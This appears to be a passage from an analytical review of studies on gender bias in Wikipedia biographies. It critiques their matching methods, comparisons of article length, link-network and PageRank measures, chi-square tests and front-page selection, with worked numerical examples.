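The correction in step 3 deals with a problem in counting shared tags. A man with 30 tags is likely to share more of them with any given woman than a man with 5, simply because he has more. Dividing each man's score by his number of tags would remove this advantage, but it goes too far the other way and favours men with very few tags. Field and colleagues therefore divided by a number in between:

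corrected number of tags = (1 − slope) × pivot + slope × number of tags

The pivot is 9.3, the average number of tags on a biography, and the slope is 0.3. With a slope of 1, the formula would give the actual number of tags. With a slope of 0, it would give 9.3 for everybody, which is the same as making no correction. The formula gives about 8.0 for a man with 5 tags (0.7 × 9.3 + 0.3 × 5) and about 15.5 for a man with 30 tags (0.7 × 9.3 + 0.3 × 30). The researchers therefore divide the second man's score by only about twice as much, although he has six times as many tags.

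Suppose the first man shares 3 tags with a woman, the second shares 6, and all the tags count equally. By a simple count, the second man is the better match. Dividing by each man's actual number of tags would make the first man a much better match, by 0.6 to 0.2. With the correction, the second man is a slightly better match, by 0.39 to 0.37.

### How they checked the pairs

A matching method can go wrong without anyone noticing, because nobody knows the right match for a given person. Field and colleagues tested theirs on simulated groups, such as sets of biographies drawn at random, which they matched as if they were a group of interest. People picked at random have nothing special in common, so their articles should look the same as those of their matches, and any difference must come from the matching. For example, a method that preferred men with many tags would produce a comparison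 group with longer articles, since longer articles tend to have more tags.

The researchers also checked, before and after matching, whether the tags were balanced, meaning each was about as common among the women as among the men. The usual measure is the difference between the two proportions divided by the typical spread of the values. If 10% of the women and 5% of the men have a certain tag, the result is 0.19. Many statisticians treat anything under 0.1 as balanced. Matching brought the two groups closer together on the tags, but this check can't show whether they still differed in traits without tags, such as press coverage or the age of the articles.

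### What the matching leaves out

Field and colleagues kept only 64,828 of the 108,915 women, or 60%. Their results describe women who have a reasonably close male counterpart in Wikipedia, and the other 40% may differ from them. For example, women in occupations with very few men are harder to match. The matched pairs will understate the bias if editors treat these women worse than others, and overstate it if editors treat them better.

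Editors assign the tags, so the tags can reflect the bias that researchers want to measure. Graells-Garrido and colleagues mention a dispute over women novelists whom editors had moved from the category "American Novelists" to "American Women Novelists". A man can't have the second tag, so it doesn't help match a woman with a man. A woman who lost the first tag no longer shares it with the male novelists most like her, so the program may match her with a man who has less in common with her.

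Reusing men also makes the averages less certain than they would be with a different man in each pair, because one man's unusual article could count up to ten times.

Field and colleagues did not match on article age, and it isn't obvious that they should have. If women's articles are newer only because campaigns have recently added many of them, age is a confounder and a fair comparison would control for it. But if editors wrote about comparable women later than about men, the delay is itself unequal treatment, and matching on age would hide it.

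Matching on occupation raises the same difficulty. Suppose Wikipedia has articles on 90 male footballers and 10 male nurses, and on 10 female footballers and 90 female nurses. Editors write 800 words about each footballer and 400 about each nurse, regardless of gender. The men's articles average 760 words and the women's 440, but comparing footballers with footballers and nurses with nurses removes the gap.

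Zero is the right answer to the question of whether editors treat a female nurse worse than a male one. But editors may neglect nursing because they think of it as women's work, in which case the 320-word gap is partly gender bias and the matched comparison has removed that bias. This is plausible, because researchers who studied the Order of Australia found that women honoured for nursing and care tended to get articles late or not at all. Field and colleagues treat the imbalance between occupations as a separate question from how editors write about comparable people. That is reasonable, but it means that a small matched gap can't be taken as the total effect of gender.

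Despite these limits, matching improves on raw comparisons. Field and colleagues report that failing to control for other traits can change a study's conclusions, and can hide biases or create false ones.

### Members of the European Parliament

Another way to hold occupation constant is to study people with the same job. In *Using the Web of Data to Study Gender Differences*, Hollink, van Aggelen and van Ossenbruggen (2018) looked up all 3,662 past and current members of the European Parliament, 969 of them women, in the Wikipedia editions of 23 languages spoken there. They measured prominence independently of Wikipedia, using parliamentary records of the number of speeches each member made and the committee chairs each held.

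The typical (median) woman had articles in 5 editions and the typical man in 4. The average was higher for men, at 6.4 compared with 5.9 for women, probably because a few men are in a great many editions. CWI, the researchers' institute, announced the study under the headline *Female members of European Parliament more likely to be featured on Wikipedia* (2018). The headline fits the medians but not the averages or most of the editions, since 13 of the 23 covered a higher percentage of the men.

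Hollink and colleagues used the speeches to test whether women faced a higher bar. Among members with at least 100 speeches, women and men both had articles in a median of 6 editions. Among the rest, the median was 4 for women and 3 for men, although a higher bar should have given women the lower median in this group. However, the speech records begin only in 1999, so members who left before then would count as having spoken little unless the researchers excluded them. Most of these early members were probably men, and their careers ended before Wikipedia existed, which could explain why the quieter men had fewer articles.

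The editions differed widely. Those of Finland, France, Germany, Poland and Sweden favoured women most, and those of Greece, Latvia, Lithuania, Malta and Slovakia favoured men most. Hollink and colleagues connect this to nationality and suggest that the first five countries sent more women to the parliament.

A made-up parliament of 500 men and 200 women shows how this could work. Each edition covers all the members from its own country and 20% of the others, regardless of gender.

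| Edition's country | Its own members | Men covered | Women covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 men, 25 women | 120 of 500 (24%) | 60 of 200 (30%) |
| B | 45 men, 5 women | 136 of 500 (27%) | 44 of 200 (22%) |

The first edition seems to favour women and the second seems to favour men, although both follow the same rule.

The actual numbers fit this explanation only loosely. In 2017 women were 39% of the members from the five countries whose editions favoured women and 31% of those from the other five. But Malta sent four women and two men, while only 13 of Poland's 47 members were women. The 2017 figures also leave out most past members. A better test would count only foreign members in each edition. If the Swedish edition still covered foreign women at a higher rate than foreign men, Sweden's own delegation could not be the reason.

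Hollink and colleagues also compared the facts that Wikidata records about each member. The median was 20 for both women and men. The facts most typical of women included identity numbers from the Finnish and Swedish parliaments, and Twitter usernames, which 15% of the women and 9% of the men had. Those most typical of men included a place of death (13% of men, 5% of women) and the names of their children. The researchers conclude that the differences reflect nationality and birth year more than gender, because the women were younger on average and came more often from certain countries. This explanation is plausible, but they based it on inspecting the lists and did not estimate the effect of each trait.

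The age explanation doesn't fit the marriage data well. Wikidata names a spouse for 5.7% of the women and 3.3% of the men. The men were older on average, so if age were the explanation, they should have more recorded marriages.

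## Article length

Researchers can compare how much editors wrote about the women and men who have biographies. Some studies have found that women's biographies are longer than men's, one found that they are clearly shorter, and others found no consistent difference. The table below lists the results, including those of *It's Not What You Think* (Young, Wigdor and Kane, 2016), which compared Wikipedia's articles on women and men running companies in the Fortune 1000, a ranking of the largest American companies.

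| Study | Data | People | Women's articles | Men's articles | Held constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reagle and Rhue | June 2010 | American National Biography | 585.5 words (median) | 906 | Same list |
| | | *The Atlantic* | 3,689.5 | 4,611 | Same list |
| | | Chambers | 1,260.5 | 1,109.5 | Same list |
| | | *TIME* | 3,099 | 3,529 | Same list |
| | | Random Wikipedia biographies | 712 | 851 | Nothing |
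| Wagner and colleagues (2015) | November 2014 | Freebase | 458 words (median) | 412 | Same list |
| | | *Human Accomplishment* | 1,121 | 820 | Same list |
| | | Pantheon | 1,106 | 1,017 | Same list |
| Graells-Garrido and colleagues | 2014 | English biographies with a known gender | 6,013 characters (mean) | 5,955 | Nothing |
| Young and colleagues | 2015 ranking | Heads of Fortune 1000 companies | Longer | Shorter | Company rank or industry |
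| Field and colleagues | March 2020 | Living people, very short articles excluded | 668.9 words (mean) | 792.4 | Traits in category tags |
| Alvarez-Ponce and Iyengar | 2024 | Biology professors in the United States | Longer | Shorter | Rank, seniority, research output |

### Lists of notable people

Reagle and Rhue concluded that article length did not differ consistently by gender. In Wikipedia, though, men's articles had a higher median length on four of their five mixed-gender lists. The exception is Chambers, which has 2,010 women with articles, more than ten times as many as any of the other four. *The Atlantic*'s list has only ten women.

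Reagle and Rhue also checked whether gender mattered more for long articles than for short ones. They took the 1,142 people who had an article in both Wikipedia and Britannica, 158 of them women, and used quantile regression. This method estimates how a trait changes a chosen point in the ranking, such as the length that 60% of articles fall below, rather than the average. At each tenth of the ranking, or decile, they estimated how much larger men's advantage in word count was in Wikipedia than in Britannica. The difference was significant only at the sixth and seventh deciles. They suggest that many moderately famous people may share some other trait, such as being professional athletes, most of whom are men.

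Chance could also explain much of this. Two gender coefficients at each of nine deciles make 18 tests, so about one should pass the usual 5% threshold by luck, and three did. Two of those three are at neighbouring deciles, which tend to give similar results.

The regression also measures the gap between men's and women's articles in words rather than as a percentage. If men's articles were 10% longer in both encyclopedias, the gap might be 30 words in Britannica and 100 in Wikipedia, because Wikipedia's articles are several times longer. The regression would count the 70-word difference as an extra advantage for men in Wikipedia.

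Wagner and colleagues found that women's articles had a higher median length than men's on all three of their lists. They suggest that volunteers may have worked to improve women's articles, or that the lists may include only very notable women alongside less notable men. Their figures fit the second explanation, because women's lead was largest on the list with the smallest share of women. Women's median was 37% higher than men's on *Human Accomplishment* (2% women), 11% higher on the Freebase list (12% women) and 9% higher on Pantheon (13% women). However, three lists are too few to establish a pattern, and the 37% figure is based on only 88 women.

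A higher bar for including women on Wikipedia could also raise the average length of their articles, because the little-known women it excluded would probably have had short ones. This may have happened among people listed in Chambers, where women were more likely than men to have no Wikipedia article. But among people listed in American National Biography, an even larger share of women had no article, and the articles on women were much shorter than those on men.

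### Occupations that point in different directions

In Graells-Garrido and colleagues' data, articles about women were on average 58 characters, or about ten words, longer than articles about men. The difference is statistically significant only because the sample is so large. Cohen's d, the difference divided by the typical spread of the values, is 0.01, and Young and colleagues count anything under 0.2 as less than a small effect.

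Some differences are larger within occupations, and they don't all favour the same gender. For each occupational group, Graells-Garrido and colleagues give a t value, which is the difference divided by its uncertainty. A large t can mean a large difference or a large group. Multiplying t by √(1/number of women + 1/number of men) separates the two by giving an approximate effect size.

| Group | Women (approx.) | Longer articles | t | Approximate effect size |
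|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 138,700 | Women's | 2.65 | 0.01 |
| Athletes | 16,800 | Women's | 2.83 | 0.02 |
| Politicians | 2,830 | Women's | 4.02 | 0.08 |
| Coaches | 140 | Women's | 2.65 | 0.23 |
| Sports managers | 70 | Women's | 2.79 | 0.33 |
| Office-holders | 4,970 | Men's | 3.77 | 0.06 |
| Nobles | 860 | Men's | 2.05 | 0.08 |
| Judges | 290 | Men's | 2.97 | 0.19 |

In 2014, gender had little to do with article length in most occupations. Among artists and scientists, the difference between men's and women's articles was not significant. It reached the level of a small effect only among coaches and sports managers, who included only about 200 women.

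Even a consistent gap within occupations can disappear or reverse in the total. In this invented example, men's articles are longer in both occupations.

| | Men | Average words | Women | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athletes | 800 | 400 | 100 | 350 |
| Artists | 200 | 1,000 | 100 | 900 |
| All | 1,000 | 520 | 200 | 625 |

Across all the articles, the women's are 20% longer on average than the men's, because half of the women are artists and editors write more about artists. If a researcher instead pairs each woman with a man of the same occupation, half of the men are artists too. The paired men's articles average 700 words, and the women's are 11% shorter. Both calculations are correct. The raw average describes what a reader who opens women's and men's biographies at random will find, while the paired one describes how much editors write about women and men who do the same work.

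### Why women's articles were shorter in 2020

Field and colleagues paired women with similar men and found that the women's articles were 16% shorter. They overstate how much this contradicts earlier findings, because they wrongly count Reagle and Rhue among the studies that found women's articles longer on average.

The paper also lists ways in which its study differed from earlier ones. The study matched people, dropped stubs, kept only living people, allowed for more than two genders and used later data. It did not test these differences separately. The extra gender categories can't matter here, since they covered only about 550 of the 444,045 people, but any of the other differences could.

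Matching probably affected the length comparison for women, because it reversed another comparison in the same study. Before matching, articles on Asian Americans averaged 737.5 words, compared with 711.4 for the American comparison group. After matching, they averaged 792.3 words, compared with 854.1 for their matches. Part of that change came from leaving out the roughly one quarter of Asian Americans who had no close match. Field and colleagues don't give an unmatched average for women in the paper, so the size of the effect on women's articles is unknown.

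The articles on the men paired with women averaged 792 words, compared with about 628 for the whole dataset. This could be because men who resemble Wikipedia's women work in fields where articles are long, as in the invented example. The method could also be partly responsible, if it did not fully correct for men with many tags, who tend to have longer articles. The correction did well in most of the researchers' tests, but for groups of articles drawn at random, it left a larger difference in length than choosing the comparison articles at random did.

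Even without matching, excluding stubs can reverse which group has longer articles on average. Suppose 40 of 100 men's articles are stubs of 100 words and the other 60 have 800 words, while 20 of 100 women's articles are stubs of 100 words and the other 80 have 700 words. With stubs included, the men's articles average 520 words and the women's 580. Without stubs, the men's average 800 and the women's 700. A larger share of stubs among men's articles would fit the 2014 finding that men were overrepresented among people covered in only one language edition, if little-known people tend to have stubs.

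The 2020 result hardly conflicts with the result from the largest 2014 list, because the two cover different people. The 2020 data include only living people, whereas Wagner and colleagues included people from Freebase only if their date of death was known. Women's articles could easily be longer than men's among the dead and shorter among the living.

Field and colleagues also compared means, while Reagle and Rhue and Wagner and colleagues compared medians. Reagle and Rhue chose medians because a few people have extremely long articles, such as the one on Jesus in Britannica. Suppose five men have articles of 300, 400, 500, 600 and 5,200 words, and five women have articles of 500, 600, 700, 800 and 900. The men's mean is twice the women's (1,400 against 700), but their median is lower (500 against 700). A few very famous men could have this effect in the 2020 data, especially as the same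 man could be matched with up to ten women. Means don't always favour men, however. Graells-Garrido and colleagues also used them, and theirs did not. Reporting both would show whether a gap affects typical articles or only the longest ones.

### The age of the articles

The women's articles in the 2020 data were also newer than the men's and had fewer revisions. The last two rows of this table divide the averages by article age.

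| | Women | Matched men | Women compared with men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age in months | 110.6 | 128.7 | 14% lower |
| Number of edits | 126.1 | 147.2 | 14% lower |
| Length in words | 668.9 | 792.4 | 16% lower |
| Edits per month of age | 1.14 | 1.14 | Equal |
| Words per month of age | 6.0 | 6.2 | 2% lower |

Editors were already revising articles about women and men at the same pace, so the simplest explanation for the gap in length is mainly that the articles about women were newer. Field and colleagues write that more attention from editors could reduce the gap, which may be true.

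This arithmetic is only suggestive because it divides one average by another instead of averaging the rate for each article. The researchers also collected ages and edit counts six months after the text. Articles don't grow steadily either, since an editor may write most of the text on the first day. If so, an article that is 14% younger should be much less than 14% shorter, and age would explain only part of the gap.

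Length followed age only loosely in the study's other groups. Articles on African Americans and on Hispanic or Latinx Americans were 5 to 6% younger than those of their matches but only 1 to 2% shorter, a difference that could be due to chance. Articles on Asian Americans were also 5% younger, but 7% shorter. Articles on transgender women were 12% younger and a third longer, though with only 134 pairs this too could be due to chance. A better test would compare women's and men's articles at the same age, for example five years after creation, which is possible because Wikipedia keeps old versions.

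The gap also does not hold for every group of women. Articles on African American women were on average 54 words longer than those on similar American men whose articles did not identify them as belonging to a racial minority, and 31 words longer than those on similar African American men, though neither difference was statistically significant.

Biology professors are the clearest case of newer articles that are also longer. Most of the articles on the women date from 2015 or later. According to Bayer and Czarking0, Alvarez-Ponce and Iyengar found that these articles were still longer than those on men with the same rank, seniority and research output, a difference very unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.00003). When they fitted article length against h-index separately for women and men, the women's articles tended to be longer at every h-index.

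After the same controls, the articles about women and men had about the same number of edits, so the average edit to a woman's article probably added more text. This fits the researchers' explanation, reported by Dolan, that volunteers dedicated to writing about women often write highly detailed articles. Ladyzhensky reports that the articles from two feminist editing campaigns were also longer than those about men.

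The 2020 and 2024 findings may conflict because of who wrote the articles. Campaign volunteers wrote or improved many of the articles on female scientists, but they probably had less effect on articles about the much larger group of all living women. If so, a study's result will depend on how many of its women come from fields that campaigns have covered.

### Length as a sign of quality

Researchers study length partly because it is an easy stand-in for quality. *Size Matters*, a 2008 conference poster by Blumenstock, proposed word count as a measure of the quality of Wikipedia articles and reported that it performed significantly better than more complicated methods. But a measure that separates excellent articles from very poor ones may still be useless for comparing averages of 669 and 792 words.

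Field and colleagues argue that a shorter article isn't always worse. Its editor may have spent less time looking for details, or more time cutting a bloated text. Some of the shorter articles they examined presented information in tables, while the matched articles used descriptive paragraphs.

Longer articles can also contain extra words that don't help the person described. Articles on non-binary people averaged about 170 words more than those on matched men, although the difference was not significant. Their "Personal Life" sections made up 8.5% of the text, compared with 2.7% for the men, which accounts for roughly 70 of the extra words. Field and colleagues note that these sections often focus on gender identity.

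Young and colleagues compared length with a separate measure of quality. They compared all 50 women who headed Fortune 1000 companies in 2015 with three groups of men: those who ran the company ranked one place above each woman's, one place below it, or closest to it in the same industry. Thirty-one of the women had an article, as did 18 to 20 of the men in each group.

The women's articles were longer than those of all three groups, with effect sizes of 0.68, 0.15 and 0.38. They also had more references and more varied ones, even though they were newer. The researchers measured quality by the grades that Wikipedia's editors give to articles, which in this sample ran from stub (a very basic description) to B (mostly complete). They found no significant difference between the women's and men's grades.

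Extra words and references may therefore not have made the women's articles better, but the test was too weak to establish this. It compared pairs of grades, and no group could have more than 20 pairs in which both people had an article. Even with 20 pairs, one gender would need the better grade in 15 of them for a significant result, and pairs with equal grades don't count. The grades are also broad. An article can get a C because it lacks important content or because it contains too much irrelevant material, so a short article and a padded one can have the same grade.

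Small samples are also sensitive to single articles. Young and colleagues removed Apple's Tim Cook from one comparison, along with the woman paired with him, because a dispute over his article had drawn so much attention to it.

Editors' grades could be biased. Graells-Garrido and colleagues cite research by Flekova, Ferschke and Gurevych, who found that people assessed the quality of biographies differently depending on the subject's gender. An article about a woman could therefore be better or worse than one about a man with the same grade, depending on whether graders are harsher or more lenient on women's articles.

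The grades also go out of date because editors assign them irregularly. Halfaker (2019), in *Interpolating Quality Dynamics in Wikipedia and Demonstrating the Keilana Effect*, calls them "sporadic and unpredictable" and notes that the usual alternative, asking experts, is expensive. He developed a method for estimating an article's quality over time and demonstrated it on biographies of women scientists. Applying a method like this to biographies of women and men with similar careers could show whether the longer articles on female biologists are also better.

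## Links between biographies and places on the front page

Readers often reach a biography through a link from another article. Ladyzhensky reports an estimate that such links bring about 20% of Wikipedia's traffic. Search engines also use links to rank their results. Researchers have therefore studied the biographies as a network, in which each article is a point and each link from one biography to another is an arrow. They ask which biographies link to which, and whether women's articles are as central as men's.

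Graells-Garrido and colleagues built the largest of these networks from English Wikipedia in 2014. They dropped the 192,674 biographies that had no link to or from another biography and kept 700,706, with 4.15 million links between them. Most links in a biography go to pages outside this network, such as those on places, clubs and films. Men's articles had 42.1 links on average and women's 39.4, but fewer than five of these went to other biographies.

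### Who links to whom

Women's articles sent 62.19% of their links to men and 37.81% to women. Men's articles sent 90.05% to men and 9.95% to women. The 62% and 10% figures mostly reflect the larger number of men in the network, about 84.4% of the people, rather than neglect of women. If editors paid no attention to gender, women's articles would send about 84% of their links to men, and men's articles would send about 16% to women. Women's articles linked to men less often than that.

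Articles about women and articles about men both linked to their own gender more often than expected from each gender's share of the people. Articles about women linked to women 2.4 times as often as expected. Articles about men linked to men only 1.07 times as often as expected, but that ratio could not exceed 1.18 because men were already 84.4% of the people. Odds allow a fairer comparison. The odds that a link led to someone of the same gender were 1.7 times the expected odds for articles about men and 3.3 times for articles about women.

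Graells-Garrido and colleagues made five null models, random networks that keep some features of the real one, to check that such patterns were not due to chance. The last column of the table uses PageRank, a measure of centrality explained below.

| Network | What it keeps from the real one | Men's links that go to women | Women's links that go to women | Men's total PageRank divided by women's |
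|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | | 9.95% | 37.81% | 6.55 |
| Random | Number of links | 15.59% | 15.61% | 5.41 |
| Links received | Links each article receives | 14.64% | 14.73% | 5.75 |
| Links sent | Links each article sends | 15.57% | 15.63% | 5.42 |
| Both | Links each article sends and receives | 14.66% | 14.61% | 5.74 |
| Small world | Typical distance and clustering | 15.55% | 15.85% | 5.41 |

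### Links that are not returned

An imbalance between the genders could still exist if women's articles link to men who do not get a link back to the women. Wagner and colleagues (2015) devised a score for this. For links from women's articles to men's, they take

L(women to men) = log (share of women's links that go to men ÷ share of all links that go to men)

and they define L(men to women) in the same way. A negative value means fewer links than chance would give. Their asymmetry score is L(women to men) − L(men to women).

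Consider an invented network in which every link is returned.

| | Links to men | Links to women | All links |
|---|---|---|---|
| From men's articles | 540 | 60 | 600 |
| From women's articles | 60 | 40 | 100 |

In this example, 60% of the links from women's articles go to men and 10% of the links from men's articles go to women, much as in the real network. But both figures come from the same 60 pairs of people. Of all 700 links, 85.7% go to men and 14.3% go to women. L(women to men) is therefore log (60 ÷ 85.7), and L(men to women) is log (10 ÷ 14.3). Both equal log 0.7, so the score is zero.

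The same holds in general. Write WM for the number of links from women's articles to men's, MW for the reverse, and WW and MM for links within each gender. The score is then

log [ WM × (MW + MM) × (WW + MW) ÷ ( MW × (WM + MM) × (WW + WM) ) ]

If every link is returned, WM equals MW, so the two sums on the top equal the two on the bottom and the score is log 1, or zero. A score other than zero therefore requires unreturned links. The score reflects only the net difference between the two directions, because an unreturned link from a woman to a man can offset one from a man to a woman.

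The score can miss an imbalance, because it is also zero whenever women's and men's articles send the same share of their links to men. Suppose women's articles send 100 links, 85 of them to men, and men's articles send 300, 45 of them to women. Both groups send 85% of their links to men, so the score is zero, even though women's articles send 40 more links to men's articles than they get from them.

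Wagner and colleagues applied the score to people from their largest list, Freebase, in six language editions. It was positive in all six, which means that women's articles sent more links to men's than they received from them. The real scores were far outside the range produced by 10,000 simulations of each of three null models, which shuffled the genders, the targets of the links or their origins. But all three kinds of shuffling destroy the tendency of articles to link to people of the same gender, and without that tendency the score falls to about zero no matter how lopsided the links are, so the simulations show little more than that the score is not noise.

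The measured bias in links was strongest in the English and Russian editions and weakest in the Spanish. The ranking of the editions had a rank correlation of 0.37 with an international index of gender inequality in the countries where people speak each language. With only six editions, the correlation would have to be about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

The English figures for 2014 allow a rough estimate of the imbalance. Women received about 14.7% of all links (the "links received" row). The observed shares average out to 14.7% only if women's articles sent about 17% of the links (0.17 × 37.81% + 0.83 × 9.95%). Links from women to men were then about 10.5% of the total, and links from men to women about 8.3%. That is roughly 127 links from women to men for every 100 from men to women, a real difference but a much smaller one than the gap between the 62% of women's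 links that went to men and the 10% of men's links that went to women.

Krivaa and Coscia counted returned links directly in their network of people from 1750 to 1950. Women's articles returned 57.6% of the links they received from men's, and men's returned 46.8% of those they received from women's. Each returned link pairs with one in the opposite direction, so both groups returned the same number, about 6,400. The rates differ because women's articles sent about 13,700 links to men's and received about 11,100. That is 123 links sent for every 100 received, close to the ratio for the whole English edition.

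### Why a link might not come back

The age of the articles probably explains some of this. Krivaa and Coscia checked the creation dates of the articles on a few randomly chosen women and on the people those articles linked to. The women's articles tended to link to men's articles that already existed, and those men's articles were less likely to link back. Somebody writing a new biography links to existing articles, but a link in the other direction appears only if somebody edits the older article. Women's articles are newer on average, so they would receive fewer links even if no editor considered gender.

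Physics has a similar pattern. *First-mover advantage explains gender disparities in physics citations* (2021) reports that papers with women as first authors had fewer citations and lower PageRank than their number predicts, and attributes this to first-mover advantage. But unlike the reference list of a published paper, an old Wikipedia article can still gain new links.

The period in which people lived can have the same effect. Suppose Wikipedia has articles on 100 people from an older generation, 90 of them men, and 100 from a younger one, 70 of them men. Each younger person's article links to three older people at random, since articles tend to mention teachers and influences, and each older person's article links to one younger person at random. On average, women's articles then contain 88 links to men's, while men's contain 48 links to women's, even though the editors ignored gender.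 Fame adds to this imbalance, because any number of articles can link to Napoleon's, but his can link to only a limited number of people.

Unreturned links between spouses are harder to justify. Wagner and colleagues (2015) recommend that if an article about a woman links to her husband's, his should link back. Marriage is useful to study because it applies equally to both people. A researcher could find every couple in Wikidata where both spouses have Wikipedia articles and count how often each article links to the other. If wives' articles linked to husbands' more often than the reverse, even among couples of equal fame whose articles were equally old, that would be much better evidence about editors than any of the totals above.

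### PageRank

A network can also give more prominence to some articles than to others. The simplest measure is the number of incoming links, but a link from a much-visited article is worth more than one from an obscure article. PageRank, which Google's founders introduced for ranking web pages, takes account of this. Imagine a reader who clicks a random link on every page, and who now and then, usually 15% of the time, jumps to a random page instead. An article's PageRank is the share of time this reader spends on it in the long run:

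PageRank of A = 0.15 ÷ N + 0.85 × the sum, over every article that links to A, of (its PageRank ÷ the number of links it sends)

Here N is the number of articles. An article scores higher when many articles link to it, when those articles are themselves central, and when they link to few others.

In the English edition of 2014, there were 5.41 men for every woman, but men's articles together had 6.55 times the PageRank of women's. Women were 15.6% of the people and had 13.2% of the PageRank, so the average man's article scored about 1.2 times as much as the average woman's. In the null model that kept the number of links each article received, the PageRank ratio was 5.75, which gives women 14.8%. A third of the shortfall therefore comes from women's articles having fewer incoming links, and the rest depends on where the links come from.

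Much of this shortfall follows from the link shares already described. The imaginary reader's next click would lead to a woman's article 37.81% of the time from another woman's article, and 9.95% of the time from a man's. Let *w* be the share of time the reader spends on women's articles. Then *w* = 0.15 × 0.156 + 0.85 × (0.3781*w* + 0.0995(1 − *w*)), which gives 14.1%. This calculation treats all articles about one gender as alike, but it accounts for more than half of the shortfall. The PageRank result is therefore largely the same finding as the link shares, and the two should not be counted as separate evidence.

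The gap also appears at the top of the ranking. In the null models, women's share of the most central articles settled near its expected value within the top 10,000. In the real network, it reached 15% only when the whole list was included. Eom and colleagues found an average of 5.2 women among the top 100 historical figures in each edition they ranked, but Wagner and colleagues (2016) point out that nobody knows how many to expect without an outside list.

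The result does not hold in every language edition. Wagner and colleagues (2015) counted incoming links in their six editions and found that men were significantly more central in five, with no clear difference in the Spanish edition. They also measured k-coreness, which finds the densely linked core of a network by repeatedly removing the articles with the fewest incoming links. By this measure, women were significantly more central than men in the Spanish edition, men were clearly more central in English and German, and there was no clear difference in French and Italian. The researchers grouped Russian with English and German, but one of their two tests found no significant difference there (p = 0.55). The other found that the distributions differed, though distributions can differ without favouring men throughout.

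Krivaa and Coscia found no significant difference in PageRank between the women and men in their network, and they attribute men's dominance of the top ranks to the larger number of men. The gap in the full English edition may come partly from less famous people, who are not in their network, or the network may be too small to reveal a modest difference.

### Testing the claim that editors favour men

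Wagner and colleagues (2016) compared women's share of the top-ranked articles in the same English data with their share in null models. The null models did not reproduce the gap, so Wagner and colleagues concluded that "there exists a bias in the generation of links by Wikipedia editors". That does not follow, because the null models leave out other possible explanations for the gap.

Randomly rewiring a network while keeping the number of links each article sends and receives rules out the explanation that men's articles just have more links. But it also removes the reasons people's articles link to each other, so a footballer's article is as likely to link to a medieval abbess as to a team-mate. Real biographies mention colleagues, rivals, teachers and relatives, most of whom share the person's occupation and period. Because women and men are unevenly spread across occupations and periods,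 editors who link every pair of acquaintances and ignore gender will still produce a network in which men's articles link mainly to men. Graells-Garrido and colleagues accept this explanation for links between women, which they say reflect the physical world and not a bias in Wikipedia. They do not apply it to centrality, although centrality largely follows from these patterns of links.

Splitting the data at 1900 is the only control for period in these studies, and it gives a mixed picture.

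| | Born before 1900 | Born since 1900 |
|---|---|---|
| Women's share of the people in the network (approximate) | 8.1% | 17.5% |
| Men's links that go to women | 6.90% | 10.53% |
| Women's links that go to women | 30.53% | 45.09% |
| Women's share of the most central articles | Below their overall share in the top 1,000, above it further down | Below their overall share throughout |

Among people born before 1900, women received about 9.8% of all links, more than their share of that group. If editors generally preferred to link to men, these women should also have received less than their share. The split by birth date leaves out links between the two groups and links to and from people without a usable birth date, which together make up about 43% of the links in the full network.

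A better null model would keep the links fixed and shuffle the genders among people with the same occupation and birth decade. If women's articles were still less central than in the shuffled networks, occupation and birth decade could not explain the gap. Even then, the gap might come from differences in people's lives. Many academies and armies excluded women, so a female scientist may have known fewer famous people than a male one, and an accurate biography would reflect that.

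### A chi-square test on a hundred links

Graells-Garrido and colleagues found that 9.95% of the roughly 3.4 million links from men's articles went to women, when they expected about 15.5%. They write that the difference was "not statistically significant", which is very odd with so many links.

They used a chi-square test, which adds up (observed − expected)² ÷ expected over the categories. With two categories, a total above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. The observed and expected values must be counts, but the published results appear if one puts in percentages, as though men's articles had sent exactly 100 links:

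(9.95 − 15.53)² ÷ 15.53 + (90.05 − 84.47)² ÷ 84.47 = 2.37

The published value is 2.38. For links from women's articles to women, the same sum gives 37.84, and the published value is 37.83. (The paper's text gives 40.54 for the same comparison, perhaps from a slightly different version of the network.)

For the same proportions, the chi-square value grows with the number of observations, so the 2.37 for 100 links becomes about 81,000 for 3.4 million. This overstates the evidence because links are not independent, as one editor may add twenty at a time. But 162 independent links would be enough to make the difference significant, so the data still show that men's articles link to women less often than would be expected from the number of biographies of women.

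The 2016 study has the same problem. Its values for men's links to women are 0.20 for people born before 1900 and 3.37 for those born since. Using percentages out of 100 reproduces both values, with women making up 8.1% and 17.5% of the people. The earlier paper's comparison of infoboxes also has this problem, and only 12 of 340 attributes passed its test. Infoboxes named a spouse for 6.86% of women and 1.56% of men, a difference that was only just significant, at 4.10, despite being based on almost 900,000 biographies. Many of the attributes that failed the test probably differ between men and women too, though some by too little to matter.

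The error made the researchers too cautious. Correcting it strengthens their evidence that the patterns exist, but not the claim about what causes them.

### Links from the rest of Wikipedia

A network of biographies leaves out the links that people receive from articles about universities, museums or historical events. Langrock and González-Bailón included these links in their evaluation of the two feminist editing campaigns. According to Ladyzhensky, women appeared less often in articles other than their own, such as those on institutions or mentors. The campaign articles also had fewer infoboxes, which contain many links. Langrock and González-Bailón advise campaigners to add infoboxes and to link to each new biography from related articles. This is sensible whatever the cause of the gap, because an editor can do it in minutes.

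Langrock says that a reader who starts at any article is much less likely to reach an article about a woman artist than one about a male artist. Taken literally, that would be true even if every artist's article were equally easy to reach, since only about a quarter of the artists on English Wikipedia in 2014 were women. A fair comparison would set the chance of reaching an individual woman's article against the chance of reaching an individual man's.

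### Selection for the front page

Volunteers choose what appears on Wikipedia's front page, which had over 148 million readers in January 2023. Appearing there gives an article far more exposure than any link can.

Wagner and colleagues (2015) counted how many women and men on their reference lists had been the subject of the English edition's featured article of the day over several years. The proportion was slightly higher for men in every year, but a chi-square test found no significant difference, and the researchers concluded that the selection "does not suffer from gender bias". The test was too weak to support that conclusion. Only one article is featured each day, on any subject, so few listed people appear in a year. If 60 did, equal treatment would produce about 7 women, since women were 12% of the largest list, and chance alone could easily reduce this to 4. Even if editors chose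 women at little more than half the rate of men, the test would therefore usually miss the bias in a single year. Combining the years would have made the test stronger.

In a much larger study, *Wikipedia’s front page ten years evolution*, Ferran-Ferrer, Centelles and Fernández (2025) collected the 22,075 biographies linked between March 2013 and February 2023 from five sections of the English front page, including "Did you know" and "On this day". Women were 29% of them, which the researchers describe as a significant gender imbalance. But women were only about 16 to 19% of all English biographies in those years, so their share of the front-page biographies was at least one and a half times their share of all biographies.

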